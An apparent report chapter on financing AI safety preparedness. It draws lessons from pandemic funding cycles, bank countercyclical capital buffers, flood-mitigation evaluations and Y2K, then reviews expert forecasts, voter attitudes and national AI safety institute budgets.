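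Covid-19 gave a reason to doubt how much early spending helps. The 2019 Global Health Security Index, which scored countries on their readiness for epidemics, ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second. Both then had higher death rates than many lower-ranked countries. Taiwan, which had rebuilt its outbreak system after SARS in 2003, and South Korea, which had done so after MERS in 2015, did much better in the first year. They also differed from the United States and the United Kingdom in border policy and in how readily people wore masks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the spending. It does suggest that laboratories and written plans are poor measures of what a country will do in an emergency.

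The response to SARS only partly fits the cycle of "panic and neglect", in which funding jumps after an outbreak and then falls back. Countries revised the International Health Regulations, which from 2007 legally required governments to build basic capacities for detecting and reporting outbreaks within five years. But there was no clear surge in funding. The rules came with no dedicated fund, and most countries missed the deadline.

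American budgets show the cycle more clearly, although terrorism began it. After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress greatly increased federal grants to states and cities for health emergencies. Trust for America's Health, a public health charity, put the main grant at $940 million in 2002 and $667 million in 2017. After inflation, the grant fell by nearly half over a period that included SARS, the 2009 flu pandemic and the West African Ebola epidemic. In December 2014, Congress approved a separate, temporary sum of about $5.4 billion for Ebola, roughly eight times the yearly grant, with much of it for work abroad.

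A fall in spending after an emergency doesn't always mean neglect, because a government needs to build a laboratory only once. But staff and surveillance need money every year, and the grant that shrank had paid for much of both in American states.

Since Covid-19, the international record has looked similar. The Pandemic Fund, hosted by the World Bank, opened in 2022 and raised about $2 billion in its first two years, roughly a tenth of the extra money the World Bank and the WHO had called for. In 2023, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent body that reviews the world's readiness, listed domestic and international financing among the weak or declining areas, according to VaccineNation's *Health preparedness is fragile warns GPMB 2023 report*. In *The power to lead for a safer world* (2025), the Independent Panel judged that a 2023 United Nations declaration had produced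 too little material progress and called on governments to close the funding gap.

In May 2026 the Monitoring Board warned that investment in global health was declining after an earlier surge, according to The Week's *Is the world becoming more vulnerable to future pandemics?* (2026). The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre, estimated that total health aid fell from about $80 billion in 2021 to about $39 billion in 2025. Most health aid pays for things other than preparedness, such as HIV treatment, so this fall is only indirect evidence of a decline in preparedness funding. The Monitoring Board exists to argue for preparedness, so it has little reason to report that funding is adequate.

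The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026) proposes funding for the years before an emergency and "Day Zero" financing for its first day. Bank regulators already have a reserve that works this way.

### The countercyclical capital buffer

A bank's capital is the funding, mostly from shareholders, that absorbs its losses. In a recession, a bank that is short of capital may stop lending to protect itself, which makes the recession worse. After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, designed a capital buffer that banks build up in good times and regulators can release in bad ones.

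The process starts with an indicator. Officials divide the total debt of households and firms by GDP and subtract the ratio's long-run trend. The difference is called the credit gap, and a large gap suggests that borrowing is growing too fast. If g is the gap in percentage points, the suggested buffer b, as a percentage of the bank's assets weighted by risk, is:

b = 2.5 × (g − 2)/8

The suggested buffer is zero when the gap is below 2 percentage points and stays at 2.5% when it is above 10. If debt is 160% of GDP and the trend is 154%, the gap is 6 points and the buffer is 1.25%.

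The national authority then decides, and it can depart from the formula, as many authorities do. If it raises the buffer, it normally gives banks up to 12 months to comply, which they can do by keeping profits instead of paying them out. A bank that falls short can keep operating, but it faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

When trouble comes, the authority can cut the requirement immediately. A bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets and a 1% buffer can then use £1 billion of capital to absorb losses or support loans. If it needs £10 of capital for every £100 of loans, that £1 billion supports £10 billion of lending.

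Covid-19 was the first large test. The crisis didn't start with a credit boom, so the credit gap gave no warning of it. The United States had never raised its buffer above zero and had nothing to release. Britain's buffer was 1% and due to rise to 2% by the end of 2020. On 11 March 2020 the Bank of England cut it to zero and estimated that this would support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses. Sweden cut its buffer from 2.5% to zero that month.

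How much lending these cuts saved is uncertain, because governments were also guaranteeing business loans and central banks were lending at low interest rates. Economists at the European Central Bank compared banks during the pandemic and found that those with little capital above their requirements lent less than those with more. This supports the idea behind the buffer but is weaker evidence for releasing it, since banks may leave released capital unused if they expect to have to rebuild it soon.

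The formula can also be late when the danger does come from credit. Statistics on debt and GDP appear months late. With a three-month delay and 12 months' notice to banks, a warning sign in January leads to a full buffer in April of the following year. The indicator can even rise in a crash. If GDP falls by 10% while debts stay the same, a debt ratio of 160% rises to 178%, and the formula's suggested buffer reaches its maximum just when banks need it released. Borio's paradox is that the financial system looks safest when it is most fragile. A regulator who waits for visible risk has to persuade bankers and ministers to be cautious at the most profitable point in the cycle.

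Several regulators have therefore adopted a "positive neutral" buffer, which applies when risks seem neither low nor high. Britain set its own at 2% and, after the pandemic, rebuilt it to that level by July 2023. *Using the countercyclical capital buffer to build resilience early in the cycle* (2025), a joint report by the European Central Bank and the European Systemic Risk Board, describes Lithuania and the Czech Republic as early adopters. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) reports that an increasing number of countries have chosen such a buffer. The Committee supports letting regulators do this but doesn't require it, and the report takes no position on whether the buffer is better than other tools.

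If capital costs a bank six percentage points a year more than borrowed money, a permanent 1% buffer on £100 billion of assets costs £60 million a year, or £1.2 billion over 20 years without a crisis. If releasing the buffer then preserves £10 billion of lending that would otherwise have stopped, the benefit covers the cost if each pound of that lending is worth at least 12p to the economy. The six-point gap is an assumption, and probably too high, because lenders charge less to a bank with more capital. On the other hand, some of the lending would have continued without the release.

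Banks provide the money for the buffer, so it doesn't compete with hospitals in a government budget. This may be one reason Britain rebuilt its buffer within about three years of releasing it, while American health emergency grants shrank for 15 years.

### The preparedness paradox

Successful prevention can look like wasted money because people never see the disaster it prevented, a problem known as the preparedness paradox. The economist Alex Tabarrok calls a version of it the "prophet's paradox" in *The Prophet's Paradox* (Marginal Revolution, 2025). A critic had cited the 1980s warnings about the ozone layer and skin cancer as an example of exaggeration. Tabarrok replied that the disaster did not happen partly because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which cut the use of ozone-depleting chemicals.

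The absence of harm doesn't show whether prevention worked or was wasted, since the outcome would have been the same if the danger had never existed. To find out, an evaluator has to compare the outcome with what would have happened without the prevention. Politicians may get less credit for prevention than for relief, which gives them a reason to cut prevention.

The millennium bug is a useful case because it had a rough comparison group. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs, and few serious failures followed. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, listed small failures, such as a video shop that charged a customer a $91,250 late fee because the tape was recorded as borrowed in 1900.

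Young's *Reflection on Y2K* reports that even companies that started their repairs late usually met the deadline. This is evidence for waiting, but not for doing nothing, because the late starters still did the work. They may also have had simpler systems, or used tools and experience that the early starters had paid for.

*Y2K successful practice for AI alignment*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, notes that engineers could also check the danger in advance by moving a computer's clock forward and seeing what broke. This showed each company directly what would happen if it did nothing.

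For floods, evaluators have to build the comparison after the event. In a loss avoidance study, they record how deep the water was where a storm hit and estimate the damage the flood would have done to each building without the mitigation. They then subtract the actual damage and compare the difference with what the mitigation cost.

After Hurricane Harvey flooded the Texas coast in 2017, FEMA studied about 1,600 properties in the flooded area that it had paid to raise or buy out. The work had cost $205 million and avoided more than $330 million of damage in that one storm, or about $1.60 for each dollar spent. But FEMA had paid about $555 million for similar work on 4,386 properties across Texas, and measured against that sum, the damage avoided was about $0.60 per dollar. Later storms will add to both returns. While the first figure helps to check whether raised houses stay dry, the statewide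 figure is closer to what a finance ministry needs, because the ministry must pay before anyone knows which properties will flood.

The estimates also depend on assumptions about buildings that no longer exist. For Harvey, FEMA treated every property as a single-storey house worth $184,871.

Florida's study of Hurricane Matthew shows the same effect of selection on a smaller scale. Of 136 mitigation projects in the storm's path, 40 prevented damage. Those 40 cost $19.2 million and avoided $81.1 million of losses, or 4.2 times their cost. The other 96 prevented no damage in that storm, and an evaluation that left them out would overstate the programme's return.

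Comparing protected buildings with unprotected ones requires less modelling. After Hurricane Harvey, the average insurance claim was about $175,000 for buildings built before their local flood rules and $87,000 for those built after. The rules probably explain part of the gap, but newer buildings can also differ in other ways, such as materials and location.

Methods like these can be used only after a hazard has struck. The GAO found that FEMA had done 22 loss avoidance studies in 20 years, on floods, hurricanes and one tornado, and none on earthquakes or wildfires. Avoided losses are even harder to estimate for epidemics, because an outbreak stopped early leaves no measurement comparable to flood depth from which to estimate the damage it would have done. The Monitoring Board thinks faster detection may have kept some recent outbreaks small, but nobody knows how large they would have become.

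### What carries over to AI

The six-to-one ratio does not transfer to AI safety, because it depends on known flood frequencies, measured repair costs and protection that lasts for decades. If the protection the disaster grants bought had lost value at a continuous 3% a year, Cook's guess for safety research in general, that alone would have cut the published ratio from 5.8 to about 2.9. At 50% a year, his guess for work that dates quickly, the ratio would have been 0.3, and the grants would have cost more than they saved.

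The worst projected harms from AI have never happened, so nobody can estimate their yearly probability by counting past cases. Fraud and AI-assisted hacking do recur, and their victims' losses can be measured. A ministry could therefore calculate returns for its work on these harms much as FEMA does, for example by comparing losses in organisations that received a new defence with losses in similar ones still waiting for it. A good return would show that the ministry can run a useful programme, but it would provide little evidence about loss of control.

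Unlike rivers, developers and criminals change their behavior in response to protection. A criminal who finds one model well defended can switch to another. Banking is the closest parallel, since banks also adapt to rules, and regulators have had to revise the buffer after seeing how it performed.

For some AI risks, testers can check a safeguard before any harm occurs. They can run a model with and without it and count how often the model helps with a dangerous task. This comparison is a good test of the safeguard if the model behaves as it would in use. It doesn't show what the public money added, because the developer might have built the same safeguard anyway. A testing institute could collect better evidence by recording, for each flaw it reports, whether the developer already knew of it, what the developer changed and how soon. It would also have to publish the tests that found nothing,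 or its record would have the same fault as a study of only the 40 Florida projects that prevented damage.

The evidence on when to fund protection carries over to AI better than the ratios do, because it depends on how governments behave and how long protection takes to build. Waiting for a test score to trigger funding could fail if the score rises too much while a team is being built. In AISI's hacking tests, models' success rate rose from 9% to 50% in two years. Suppose a ministry had started recruiting testers when the rate reached 25%, and needed a year to build a team. If the rate rose steadily, the team would have started work when models were already completing about 45% of the tasks. Waiting for a serious incident instead of a score could take longer still.

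A ministry could copy the positive neutral buffer by paying for a small permanent team and agreeing in advance on a reserve that it can release after a warning. The permanent part should probably be smaller relative to the reserve than it is in banking, because bank capital keeps its value until it is needed and can cover almost any kind of loss, while a team needs salaries every year and its tests go out of date. But the team must still be large enough to train the people hired with the reserve, or the reserve won't be useful.

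Such a team would also need to practise. Countries with high readiness scores did badly against Covid-19, so a ministry that counts its testers and computers may still not know whether it could respond. It could find out by giving the team an unfamiliar model at short notice and timing how long the team takes to produce a result ministers can use.

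## How experts and voters judge risks before harm occurs

To keep funding a permanent testing team in a quiet period, ministers need some reason to think that danger is growing, and voters who will accept the cost. The reasons come mostly from experts, and enough of their forecasts can now be checked against events to give some idea of how accurate they are.

According to a Bloomberg article in a Greek reprint by Insider.gr, people who predicted an AI catastrophe seemed to be losing the argument for most of the two years before the summer of 2026, until a run of security incidents brought their fears to a wider public. If experts only react to the news, their support for safety research should have been low before those incidents.

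### What AI researchers want

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, released in September 2026, presents its latest results, but the answers date from December 2024, well within the quiet period. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies. It analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

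In the table, human-level AI means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Round | Researchers analysed | Response rate | Year with an even chance of human-level AI | Want more priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 70% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 72% |

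The last column shows that most of these researchers wanted more safety research long before the incidents of 2026. The total rose most between 2016 and 2022, and hardly changed after ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022. Opinion did become stronger, with a third of respondents choosing "much more" in 2023, over twice the share in 2016, as AI Impacts pointed out at the time.

Respondents rated how much society should prioritise safety research compared with how much it does already. The field grew greatly between 2016 and 2024, so "more" meant a higher level in each successive survey. But the question doesn't include the cost or what society would have to give up. Some respondents would also benefit, because the survey's definition of safety research includes work on making AI systems easier to understand, which many of them already do. A finance ministry can conclude that researchers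 think the subject deserves higher priority than it gets, but not that they would take £100 million from medical research to pay for it.

A more familiar complaint is the low response rate. One reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace 2024) argued that researchers who don't worry about AI are less likely to open such a survey and would have answered differently. If 72% of the tenth who replied want more safety research, at least about 48% of the others would have to agree for a majority of everyone invited to want it. That seems likely, but the survey can't establish it.

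The sample may also be skewed the other way, because researchers at the leading AI companies now publish less at these venues and are probably underrepresented. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, also before the incidents. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at those companies. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

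Researchers agree less about the danger itself. In the 2024 survey, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18%. Four versions of the question got similar answers in 2023, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which suggests that the estimates don't depend on a single alarming question. Portfolio mentions a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. Both results can be true, because someone may put the chance of disaster at 10% and still worry more about fake videos. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would make false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for powerful AI with the wrong goals.

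Their views on pace were almost evenly split in 2024, with 34% preferring faster global development, 34% slower and 29% the current speed. After the incidents, Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reported a survey by the news site Cybernews of 103 researchers, conducted between 1 and 9 October 2026. Nearly 40% of them wanted slower development and another 16% a temporary pause. The samples and questions differ too much to measure a change, but opinion on slowing down may well have responded more to the incidents than opinion on safety research, which had less room to rise.

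Experts are a worse guide to which danger a ministry should prepare for. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. After three rounds in late 2025, no concern came close to a majority among the 272 experts. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 27% of the experts put them in their top three, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

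The same experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, meaning more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. If they are right, the expected number of these 18 risks that cause a catastrophe by 2030 is at least 1.8. If the risks were also independent, the chance that none would do so would be below 15%. They aren't independent, since a single cyberattack could count under several headings, but events could still show the forecast to be wrong within a few years, which is sooner than most forecasts of AI disaster can be checked.

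There is more agreement about what to fund when the danger is unclear. In *Expert Survey*, 53 specialists rated 105 areas of AI safety and security research for importance and for how much progress seemed possible. The areas they rated most promising centred on early warning and monitoring, including tests for particular dangerous abilities. The argument from option value also favours funding this work. However, the specialists may have a professional interest in such tests, and they rated research areas rather than budgets.

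### Forecasts compared with events

Over eight years, the dates in the AI Impacts table moved 19 years earlier. A careful forecaster should be about as likely to move a date later as earlier, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that forecasters were too slow to respond to the evidence. However, different people answered each time, and from 2023 AI Impacts invited authors from six venues instead of two. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents in 2019. Their combined date moved later, from 2062 to 2076, but the group was small and the change could have been due to chance.

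The wording of a question affects forecasts even more than the year of the survey. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, researchers gave an even chance that AI could do every task by 2042. When asked instead when every occupation could be automated, they gave an even chance by 2098, 56 years later.

Some forecasts about particular AI abilities can already be checked, though dates this far off can't. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. The superforecasters' median forecast for when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the AI experts' was 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute checked four such questions about AI tests and found that, on average, the superforecasters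 had given the actual results a 9.7% chance and the experts 24.6%.

The institute's newer panel may also be underestimating AI progress. In April and May 2026, its AI experts gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, and its superforecasters gave 2047. Both forecasts used a demanding definition and assumed that it arrives this century. According to another of the institute's 2026 reports, recent test scores suggest that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

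AISI also had to revise its estimates toward faster progress. In 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete, measured by how long they take a human expert, was doubling about every eight months. In 2026 it shortened this to less than five months, and the newest models then exceeded the faster trend. Over two years, doubling every eight months multiplies task length by 8, while doubling every five months multiplies it by 28. A ministry that planned its tests on the first estimate would soon find them too easy, even if that estimate was right at the time and progress later sped up.

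Other forecasts were too early, or at least moved later. On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, the median date for the first general AI system was 2031 in December 2024 and October 2032 in July 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, has moved his forecasts in both directions. A few years ago, his median date for AI that could replace nearly all remote workers was 2027. By March 2026, his median for AI as good as top experts at almost every mental task was 2030. In November he said that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). These forecasts are for three slightly different events, so they aren't directly comparable, but an official who based a spending plan on them would have had to revise it twice.

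The new evidence behind his latest change was a report by METR, a research group that measures AI abilities. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that, judged by test scores, AI development there was already going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), experts and superforecasters in August 2025 had put the chance that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029 at 8% to 20%. METR's finding suggests that those odds were too low, but it isn't conclusive, because METR found a doubling rather than a tripling, used a different measure, and Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report.

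Experts have mostly underestimated what AI systems can do, judging by the forecasts that can be checked so far. This record is much less useful for judging forecasts of harm. Someone who correctly predicted every test result since 2022 could still be badly wrong about the chance of a catastrophe, because that also depends on what criminals, companies and governments do with AI systems.

### What a better forecast is worth

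Given this record, a funder might want to pay for better forecasts before setting a budget. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook 2022) tries to estimate how much they would help, using a spending model that Tristan Cook built with Corlouer. The funder in the model is unsure which of two views is right. The median arrival date for artificial general intelligence is 2027 on the early view and 2039 on the later one, which Cook took from Metaculus.

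Let U(s, w) be the chance of success if the funder follows spending schedule s and view w is correct, with a small discount for later success. A funder who wrongly believes in late arrival follows the schedule that is best for late arrival. The gain from learning the truth is then:

gain = U(early schedule, early arrival)/U(late schedule, early arrival) − 1

Cook's summary gives this gain as 40%, which would raise a 10% chance of success to 14%. Correcting the opposite mistake, a firm belief in early arrival when late arrival is right, gains 20%. Cook found little or no benefit when the funder's confidence in one view changed by less than 10 percentage points, and very little when it moved between 40% and 60%.

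A funder who starts out undecided has little to gain from a slightly better forecast, because small departures from the best schedule cause little loss. If the loss grows roughly with the square of the error, an error a fifth as large causes only a twenty-fifth of the loss. A correction of 20 points would then gain about 1.6% instead of 40%. The square is a rough approximation, and Cook's charts show some sudden jumps.

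Even a perfect forecast has an expected gain of less than 40%, because the funder will probably learn that the existing plan was about right. A funder who thinks late arrival is 90% likely and pays to find out the truth has a 10% chance of the 40% gain, so the expected gain is about 4%.

The summary of Cook's post overstates how clear it is which mistake is worse. His analysis later in the post finds that the greatest gains go to people who are very confident of early arrival and wrong, which is the reverse of the summary. Spending too fast leaves too little money for later, and spending too slowly leaves the funder unprepared, but neither is necessarily worse. Cook also argued that his results probably understated the value of discovering that arrival is early, because donors were spending too little even for late arrival. He had less confidence in these results than in the original model,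 and expected smaller gains if the model's inputs were allowed to vary. The size of the gains, some tens of per cent for a complete change of mind, is more believable than the ranking of who gains most.

Cook's post also shows how the median date changes as the funder puts more weight on early arrival:

| Weight on the early view | One chance in four by | Median | Three chances in four by |
|---|---|---|---|
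| 0% | 2030 | 2039 | 2060 |
| 25% | 2027 | 2033 | 2051 |
| 50% | 2026 | 2030 | 2041 |
| 75% | 2025 | 2028 | 2034 |
| 100% | 2025 | 2027 | 2030 |

*TasteVal* (2026) measures how well AI systems choose which experiments to run. Putting its result into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model for advanced AI, moves that model's median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028, though *TasteVal* calls this substitution naive. In Cook's table, a shift of that size is like raising the probability of the early view from 50% to about 70%. By the rough rule above, that would make little difference to the best schedule.

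But Cook was writing in 2022, when 2030 was more than seven years away. In late 2026, the same shift cuts the expected wait from nearly four years to about two. A ministry that needs a year to recruit a team and another to train it will then be ready in time only if it starts at once. Small revisions to the forecast matter more as the date gets closer, because the time needed to build the team stays the same.

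### Planning for many dates

Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) that because well-informed people have disagreed for years about when AI will transform the world, nobody should be confident in a narrow range of dates. His median estimate is 2038, with a 10% chance that it happens within three years and a 10% chance that it takes more than a century. Kokotajlo's estimates at the time were nearly as wide. He considered 2028 the most likely year, but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then and a 10% chance of arrival after 2050.

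Ord expects government ministers to make two mistakes when experts are uncertain. One is to pick whichever credible date suits them, and the other is to wait for the uncertainty to clear. He thinks it probably won't clear until the events are already happening, when only crude and hurried responses will be left. This is a reason not to wait for better forecasts of the date, but it doesn't rule out waiting for evidence about whether a particular danger is real, which tests may supply much sooner.

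He recommends spreading work across the dates when advanced AI might arrive. He argues that governments, universities and charities should do more to guard against early arrival, because they are least prepared for it. People who already specialise in AI risk may have focused too much on early arrival and neglected projects that take five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field or training students.

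Ord gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years. A five-year project therefore has about a one in five chance of being useless, so it keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. A three-year training programme keeps about 90%. Funders have little reason to refuse long projects because AI might arrive early, unless they think early arrival is far more likely than Ord does. Under Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast, a four-year project keeps only half its value.

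The value of safety work depends on more than the chance of arriving too late. Ord points out that fewer people work on AI safety now than will later, which makes direct work more valuable now, as in Cotton-Barratt's model. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* adds that the amount of good a funder can do under short or long timelines also depends on how good the future would be if people avoided an AI takeover, and concludes that the answer varies with the problem and the resources available. Ord's advice therefore rules out a budget that makes sense only if one forecast is right, but it doesn't provide a percentage for each date.

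Cook's calculation supports Ord on this point. A funder who thinks a wide range of dates is plausible already has a spending schedule close to the best one for those beliefs, and gains little from arguing about whether the median is 2036 or 2038. Keeping a permanent testing team on a steady budget also takes less foresight than raising spending just before the danger, because an official only has to believe that the danger might come within the next decade or so, without having to forecast the date.

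Ord's estimate also shows why a minister might choose not to prepare now. If there is an 80% chance that transformative AI is more than five years away, much of the benefit of doing so will probably come after the next election.

### Why voters reward relief more than prevention

In 2009 the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra published the best-known test of whether voters reward preparation. They compared federal disaster spending in more than 3,000 American counties with the results of presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They looked at changes within each county so that lasting differences between counties, such as how often they flood or which party they usually support, would not distort the results.

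Healy and Malhotra found that the president's party did better in counties that had received more disaster relief, but gained nothing detectable from spending on preparedness. They also compared preparedness spending with the damage that followed, and estimated that each dollar prevented about $15 of future damage. On these figures, voters rewarded politicians for the less useful kind of spending, and the government spent accordingly, putting about $3 billion a year into relief and $200 million into preparedness.

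The estimated return of $15 per dollar spent is well above the National Institute of Building Sciences' estimate of about $6 for mitigation grants. The $15 estimate comes from statistical comparisons between places, so it could also reflect better local government in the counties that sought the grants. Still, the argument doesn't depend on the full $15, because preparedness would be worth funding at a fifth of that return.

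The study shows that politicians got no votes from the preparedness spending of that period, which gives them a good reason to neglect it. But the spending was $200 million a year, less than a dollar per American, and voters could easily have failed to notice it. Voters can't reward a programme they don't know about, whatever they think of prevention, so the study doesn't prove that they would ignore a large and visible one.

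Voters' gratitude for disaster relief doesn't last very long either. Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller studied Germany after the river Elbe flooded in August 2002, a few weeks before a national election. The governing party's vote rose by about seven percentage points in the flooded districts, which had received generous aid. About a quarter of that gain remained at the next election in 2005, and none in 2009. Even so, a politician gains more from voters' gratitude for relief just before an election than from preventing a flood.

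*Preventing Prevention*, a 2019 article by Sean Gailmard and John Patty, argues that politicians provide too little prevention even if voters are perfectly rational, rather than short-sighted as many people say. Voters can see that people need help after a flood, but before one they can't easily tell whether the danger justifies the spending. They also know that some politicians will want to spend for other reasons.

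Suppose, for example, that 80 out of 100 ministers are honest and pay for prevention only when the danger is real, which is 30% of the time. The other 20 always pay for it, because their friends get the contracts. Voters can't tell whether the danger is real. On average, 24 honest ministers and 20 dishonest ones will pay for prevention, so a minister who does so has only a 55% chance of being honest. A minister who refuses is certainly honest. An honest minister who acts on a real danger therefore sees voters' trust fall from 80% to 55%. Paying for relief after a disaster leaves trust at 80%, because both kinds of minister do it.

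Better information about the danger should help if voters are suspicious, but it won't help much if they are short-sighted. In the example, if an independent body announces that the danger is real, voters see 24 honest ministers and 6 dishonest ones paying for prevention, so trust returns to 80%. A testing institute could do this for AI, but only if voters trust it and it publishes enough of what it finds. If it shares its worst results with ministers in secret, it may help them decide well but leave them unable to justify the decision publicly.

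Survey experiments give some support to the second explanation. For a 2012 article, Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews described a policy to American respondents and varied how long its benefits would take to arrive. Support was lower when the wait was longer, but most of the drop came from doubt that the benefits would ever arrive rather than from short-sightedness, especially among people who didn't trust the government. In a second study, from 2017, people were more willing to pay for public investment when they expected the institutions in charge to deliver it.

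These experiments are evidence against the claim that voters don't care about the future. They don't overturn Healy and Malhotra's result, because people give up nothing when they answer a survey, while voters in a real election have to weigh prevention against everything else the government has done. The experiments also concerned benefits that people would eventually notice, such as better services, so they don't show how voters respond to the preparedness paradox.

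### Public concern about AI in 2026

American concern about AI rose quickly in 2023 and then held steady. In polling by the Pew Research Center, the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI went from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. It was 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. Concern lasted at least two years without a major disaster, which doesn't fit the idea that the public loses interest as soon as the news moves on. The concern may have been weak, though, since people can tell a pollster they are worried and never think about the subject again.

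It is hard to say how much concern rose after the incidents of summer 2026. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, published in November 2026, found that 10% of the public and 33% of people who work with AI took a favourable view of its long-term impact. Pew's 2025 figures were higher, at 17% of the public and 56% of experts, but the two studies used different samples and wording, so the gap is not reliable evidence of a trend.

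NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites a survey by the AI Policy Institute, an American group that favours regulation, in which 83% of Americans wanted to regulate AI or slow its development. In a 2023 poll by the institute, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development. The higher figure can't show an increase, because it includes people who want regulation without a slowdown. Concern was clearly high by the autumn of 2026. Estimating the rise reliably would require asking similar samples the same question before and after July.

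High concern is also weak evidence that people would pay for safety research. It is easy to support a rule against reckless development, because it seems to cost taxpayers nothing. People may also worry about problems that the research doesn't address. Inaccurate information was among the most pressing concerns in both *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* and Pew's survey. The public also tends to expect slower progress than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, it expected less progress in 71% of the forecasts, according to Portfolio. Someone who worries about fake videos and doubts that AI will get much better has little reason to fund research on losing control of it.

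Pollsters could test this fairly easily. The extra £120 million for AISI comes to about £4 for each household in Britain, so they could ask one random group whether it supports paying £4 a household for AI testing, and another whether it would rather spend that money on hospitals. If support were much lower in the second group, ministers would know that the concern shown in polls won't protect a testing budget in a difficult year. A third group could read a short summary of the testers' findings before answering. That would show whether evidence makes people more willing to pay, as Gailmard and Patty's account predicts. Repeating the survey in a year without incidents would show whether that willingness lasts.

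## What governments and donors have spent on AI safety, and why

Budgets are better evidence than polls of what a country is willing to do about AI safety, because people who tell a pollster they want safer AI don't have to pay for it. But budgets are easy to misread, because the same money can make the news several times before anyone spends it. First a minister announces a sum. In the United States, Congress may then authorise it, which permits a programme without providing any money. A legislature appropriates money by giving officials the legal power to spend it. The accounts show what officials spent, often a year or more after the announcement.

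### Public budgets since 2023

The table covers national bodies that test AI systems, along with a new British unit for responding to AI incidents.

| Date | Body | Amount | Years covered | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | UK taskforce, later AISI | £100m | Not split by year | Announced |
| March 2024 | US institute, now CAISI | Up to $10m | Fiscal 2024 | Appropriated |
| April 2024 | Canadian institute | C$50m | Five years | Announced |
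| March 2025 | US institute | About $10m | Fiscal 2025 | Appropriated |
| April 2025 | AISI | £66m | 2025/26 | Allocated by its department |
| June 2025 | AISI | £240m | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Planned |
| 2025 | EU AI Office | About €9m | Length of the contracts | Out to tender |
| December 2025 | Australian institute | A$29.9m | From 2026 | Announced |
| January 2026 | CAISI | $10m | Fiscal 2026 | Appropriated |
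| July 2026 | CAISI | $20m a year | Future years | Proposed in a bill |
| October 2026 | AISI | £120m extra | None given | Announced |
| October 2026 | UK National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | None given | Announced |

None of these figures is a record of money spent. Parliament votes on a few large totals for each department and leaves ministers to divide them up, so it did not vote on the British figures separately.

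Britain began funding AI safety in April 2023, when the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The taskforce was meant to help British organisations build and adopt safe AI, so testing was only part of its job. By November it had become the AI Safety Institute. The government promised to keep the institute's annual funding at its 2024/25 level until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money.

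The American institute has had about $10 million a year since fiscal 2024. Its budget stayed level when the Commerce Department renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and told it to concentrate on demonstrable dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on defending American companies against foreign regulation. Representative Jay Obernolte's bill would double its budget, to about a fifth of what he thought it needed. Bills of this kind usually only authorise money, in which case the appropriations committees would still have to provide it. AISI's planned £60 million a year is roughly eight times what CAISI gets.

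Other governments have committed smaller sums. Canada committed C$50 million over five years, about 2% of an AI package that went mostly to computing power. Australia set aside A$29.9 million for an institute due to open in early 2026. The European Commission invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to help its AI Office test for dangers such as loss of control and help with weapons. The Commission needs those tests to meet its existing legal duty to enforce the EU's AI Act. All three made these decisions before the security incidents of summer 2026, which shows that governments will pay for some testing without an alarming event, though these amounts were small enough to require little sacrifice.

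### Britain's four-year plan

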